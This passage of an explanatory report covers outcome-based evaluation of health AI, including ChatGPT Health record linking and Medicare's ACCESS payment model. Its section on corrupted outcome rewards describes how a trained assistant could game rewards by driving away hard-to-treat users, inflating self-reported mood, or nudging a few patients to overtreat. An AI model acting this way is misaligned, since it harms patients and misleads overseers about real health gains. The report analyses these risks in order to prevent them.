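Each of these methods requires access to both the conversations and what happened afterwards. OpenAI came closer to having both on 23 July 2026, when it began letting American adults link medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. It had offered an earlier version to a limited group since January, using a company called b.well to access the records, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. If the 52-year-old linked theirs, the data could show whether their blood pressure fell and whether a doctor prescribed anything.

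OpenAI's terms rule out the most direct way of learning from this. OpenAI says it doesn't train its foundation models on linked records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's training setting. That setting still applies to conversations that use no linked data. So OpenAI may be allowed to train on a health conversation with no known outcome, but not on one that used the record where the outcome would appear.

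The promise covers training and advertising, not a study of whether users got healthier. But linking records to get better answers doesn't mean agreeing to take part in research. Any study should ask users first, and those who say yes will probably differ from those who don't. Comparing people who linked their records with people who didn't would have the same problem, since the two groups may differ in how ill they are and how much they worry about it. A fair trial would randomise people who had already linked their records and agreed to take part.

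People can also withdraw. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the company deletes synced data within 30 days after someone disconnects the source. This protects the user but leaves a gap in the follow-up that may not be random. According to the same page, ChatGPT at launch asked by default before using linked data in an answer. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions". More answers may now draw on the records, but the ban on training remains.

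The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't cover consumer health apps, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Users of the consumer version therefore depend mostly on the company's own promises and on other laws.

Hospitals and clinics could also hold the data. In September, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between its product for health care organisations and Epic, a widely used medical records system. Within HIPAA's rules, a hospital could compare its own patients' outcomes under different versions of a tool. The hospital would miss admissions to other hospitals and whatever patients asked a chatbot at home.

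### Medicare's payments for outcomes

The largest current attempt to pay for health outcomes from this kind of technology is ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that opened on 5 July 2026 and is due to run for ten years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Organisations get a fixed sum for looking after someone's condition for a year. They can use any mix of clinicians, apps, devices and AI, as long as a physician oversees the care.

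CMS withholds half of the money until the year is over. For high blood pressure, its example target is a 10-point fall in the upper number or a final reading below 130/80. In the first year, an organisation earns full payment if at least half of the patients who complete the year meet all their targets. If 40% do, it earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of full payment, and it can't lose more than half of the payment this way. The organisation must report measurements at the end of the year even if a patient met the target earlier, so a brief improvement isn't enough.

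The targets are all early outcomes: blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, blood sugar, and questionnaires about pain, depression and anxiety. None of them measures admissions or deaths. The payment formula also has no comparison group, so an organisation can meet its targets with patients who would have improved anyway, and a good result doesn't show how much any AI contributed.

No patient can complete a full year before July 2027, so no annual results will be available before then. Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* reports that by October, 160 organisations had enrolled and health plans covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payments. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the scheme will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco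 next spring.

CMS wants to go further. Its roadmap for clinical AI, published in November, proposes outcome-based payment for chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* also describes plans to collect data on how AI tools perform once they are in use. CMS has not settled how much data to collect. A federal official quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* said the agency wants only what it needs to know that the technology works and does no harm, without a burdensome new reporting system.

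### What outcome rewards could corrupt

Outcomes are harder to fake than a checklist, but an organisation or a model can still raise its results without making anyone healthier. In the ACCESS rules, CMS has tried to anticipate several ways of doing this.

The easiest way to raise the success rate is to choose patients who will do well. People join ACCESS voluntarily and enrol directly with an organisation, which can advertise wherever it expects to find motivated patients. It can drop enrolled patients only for a few reasons, such as a move out of the area or a documented loss of contact. But patients may leave after 90 days, and the success rate covers only those who complete the year. Suppose 45 of 100 patients are on course to meet their targets, which would earn the organisation 90% of the payment. If 12 of the other 55 leave, the rate becomes 45 out of 88, or 51%, and the organisation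 earns the full amount, so it would have little financial reason to persuade them to stay.

An AI model could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If training rewards lower average blood pressure among the people who keep using an assistant, answers that discourage the people whose blood pressure is hardest to lower from staying will get more reward. Counting everyone who started using the assistant, including those who stopped, removes most of that extra reward.

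The starting reading also affects whether a target is met. Someone whose blood pressure averages 150 may enrol on a day when it reads 162. If it reads 150 a year later, the organisation has met a target of a 10-point fall without doing anything. A week of readings would be a fairer starting point than a single one. Fixed targets, such as below 130, also reward some improvements more than others. A fall from 138 to 129 counts as a success, while a fall from 190 to 181 doesn't, though the person at 190 was in more danger.

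Self-reports are the easiest results to influence. An assistant that asks about mood straight after a cheerful conversation will get more positive answers than one that asks on a random morning. It could also teach people, without telling them to lie, that a good patient reports progress. It is safest for someone else to ask the questions, at times the assistant can't choose. Blood pressure readings are easier to protect from this influence, and ACCESS payments allow for the cost of a cuff that sends them over a mobile network.

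Averages can hide rare harms. For example, an assistant could lower the blood pressure of 10,000 people by 3 points on average but persuade five of them to double their tablets, causing each to faint and break a hip. The average would hardly change, and the five people's lower blood pressure would count as a success. CMS says it will look for signs of excessive treatment and may remove organisations that persistently overtreat.

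Risk adjustment partly corrects for the selection of patients. It compares actual outcomes with those expected from people's ages and illnesses. Suppose 30 of one assistant's users go into hospital where 40 would be expected, and 20 of another's where 16 would be expected. The second assistant has the lower count, but the first has the lower ratio of actual to expected, 0.75 against 1.25. But the adjustment can account only for what is in the records. Two people with the same age and diagnoses can differ greatly in how determined they are to get well, and an organisation can raise its expected number by recording more diagnoses. CMS plans to publish risk-adjusted results for each organisation. In January it had not yet explained its method, or whether the adjustment would affect the threshold for payment, according to Mondaq's *Application Window Opens Soon For CMS ACCESS Model*. Where a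 developer can randomly assign users to assistants, doing so deals with selection better than any adjustment.

For rare harms, developers can add a safety constraint, which means improving the average outcome only while serious harms stay below a fixed limit. Better blood pressure control could then not make up for missing more strokes than the limit allows. But showing that a harm is rare takes a lot of data. If researchers check n cases and find no harm, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that an assistant mishandles fewer than one emergency in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 real emergencies and find no mistakes.

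Developers can also use the rubric for single answers to test every new version of a model on written emergency cases. They can then refuse to release any version that fails, even if it improves users' average blood pressure.
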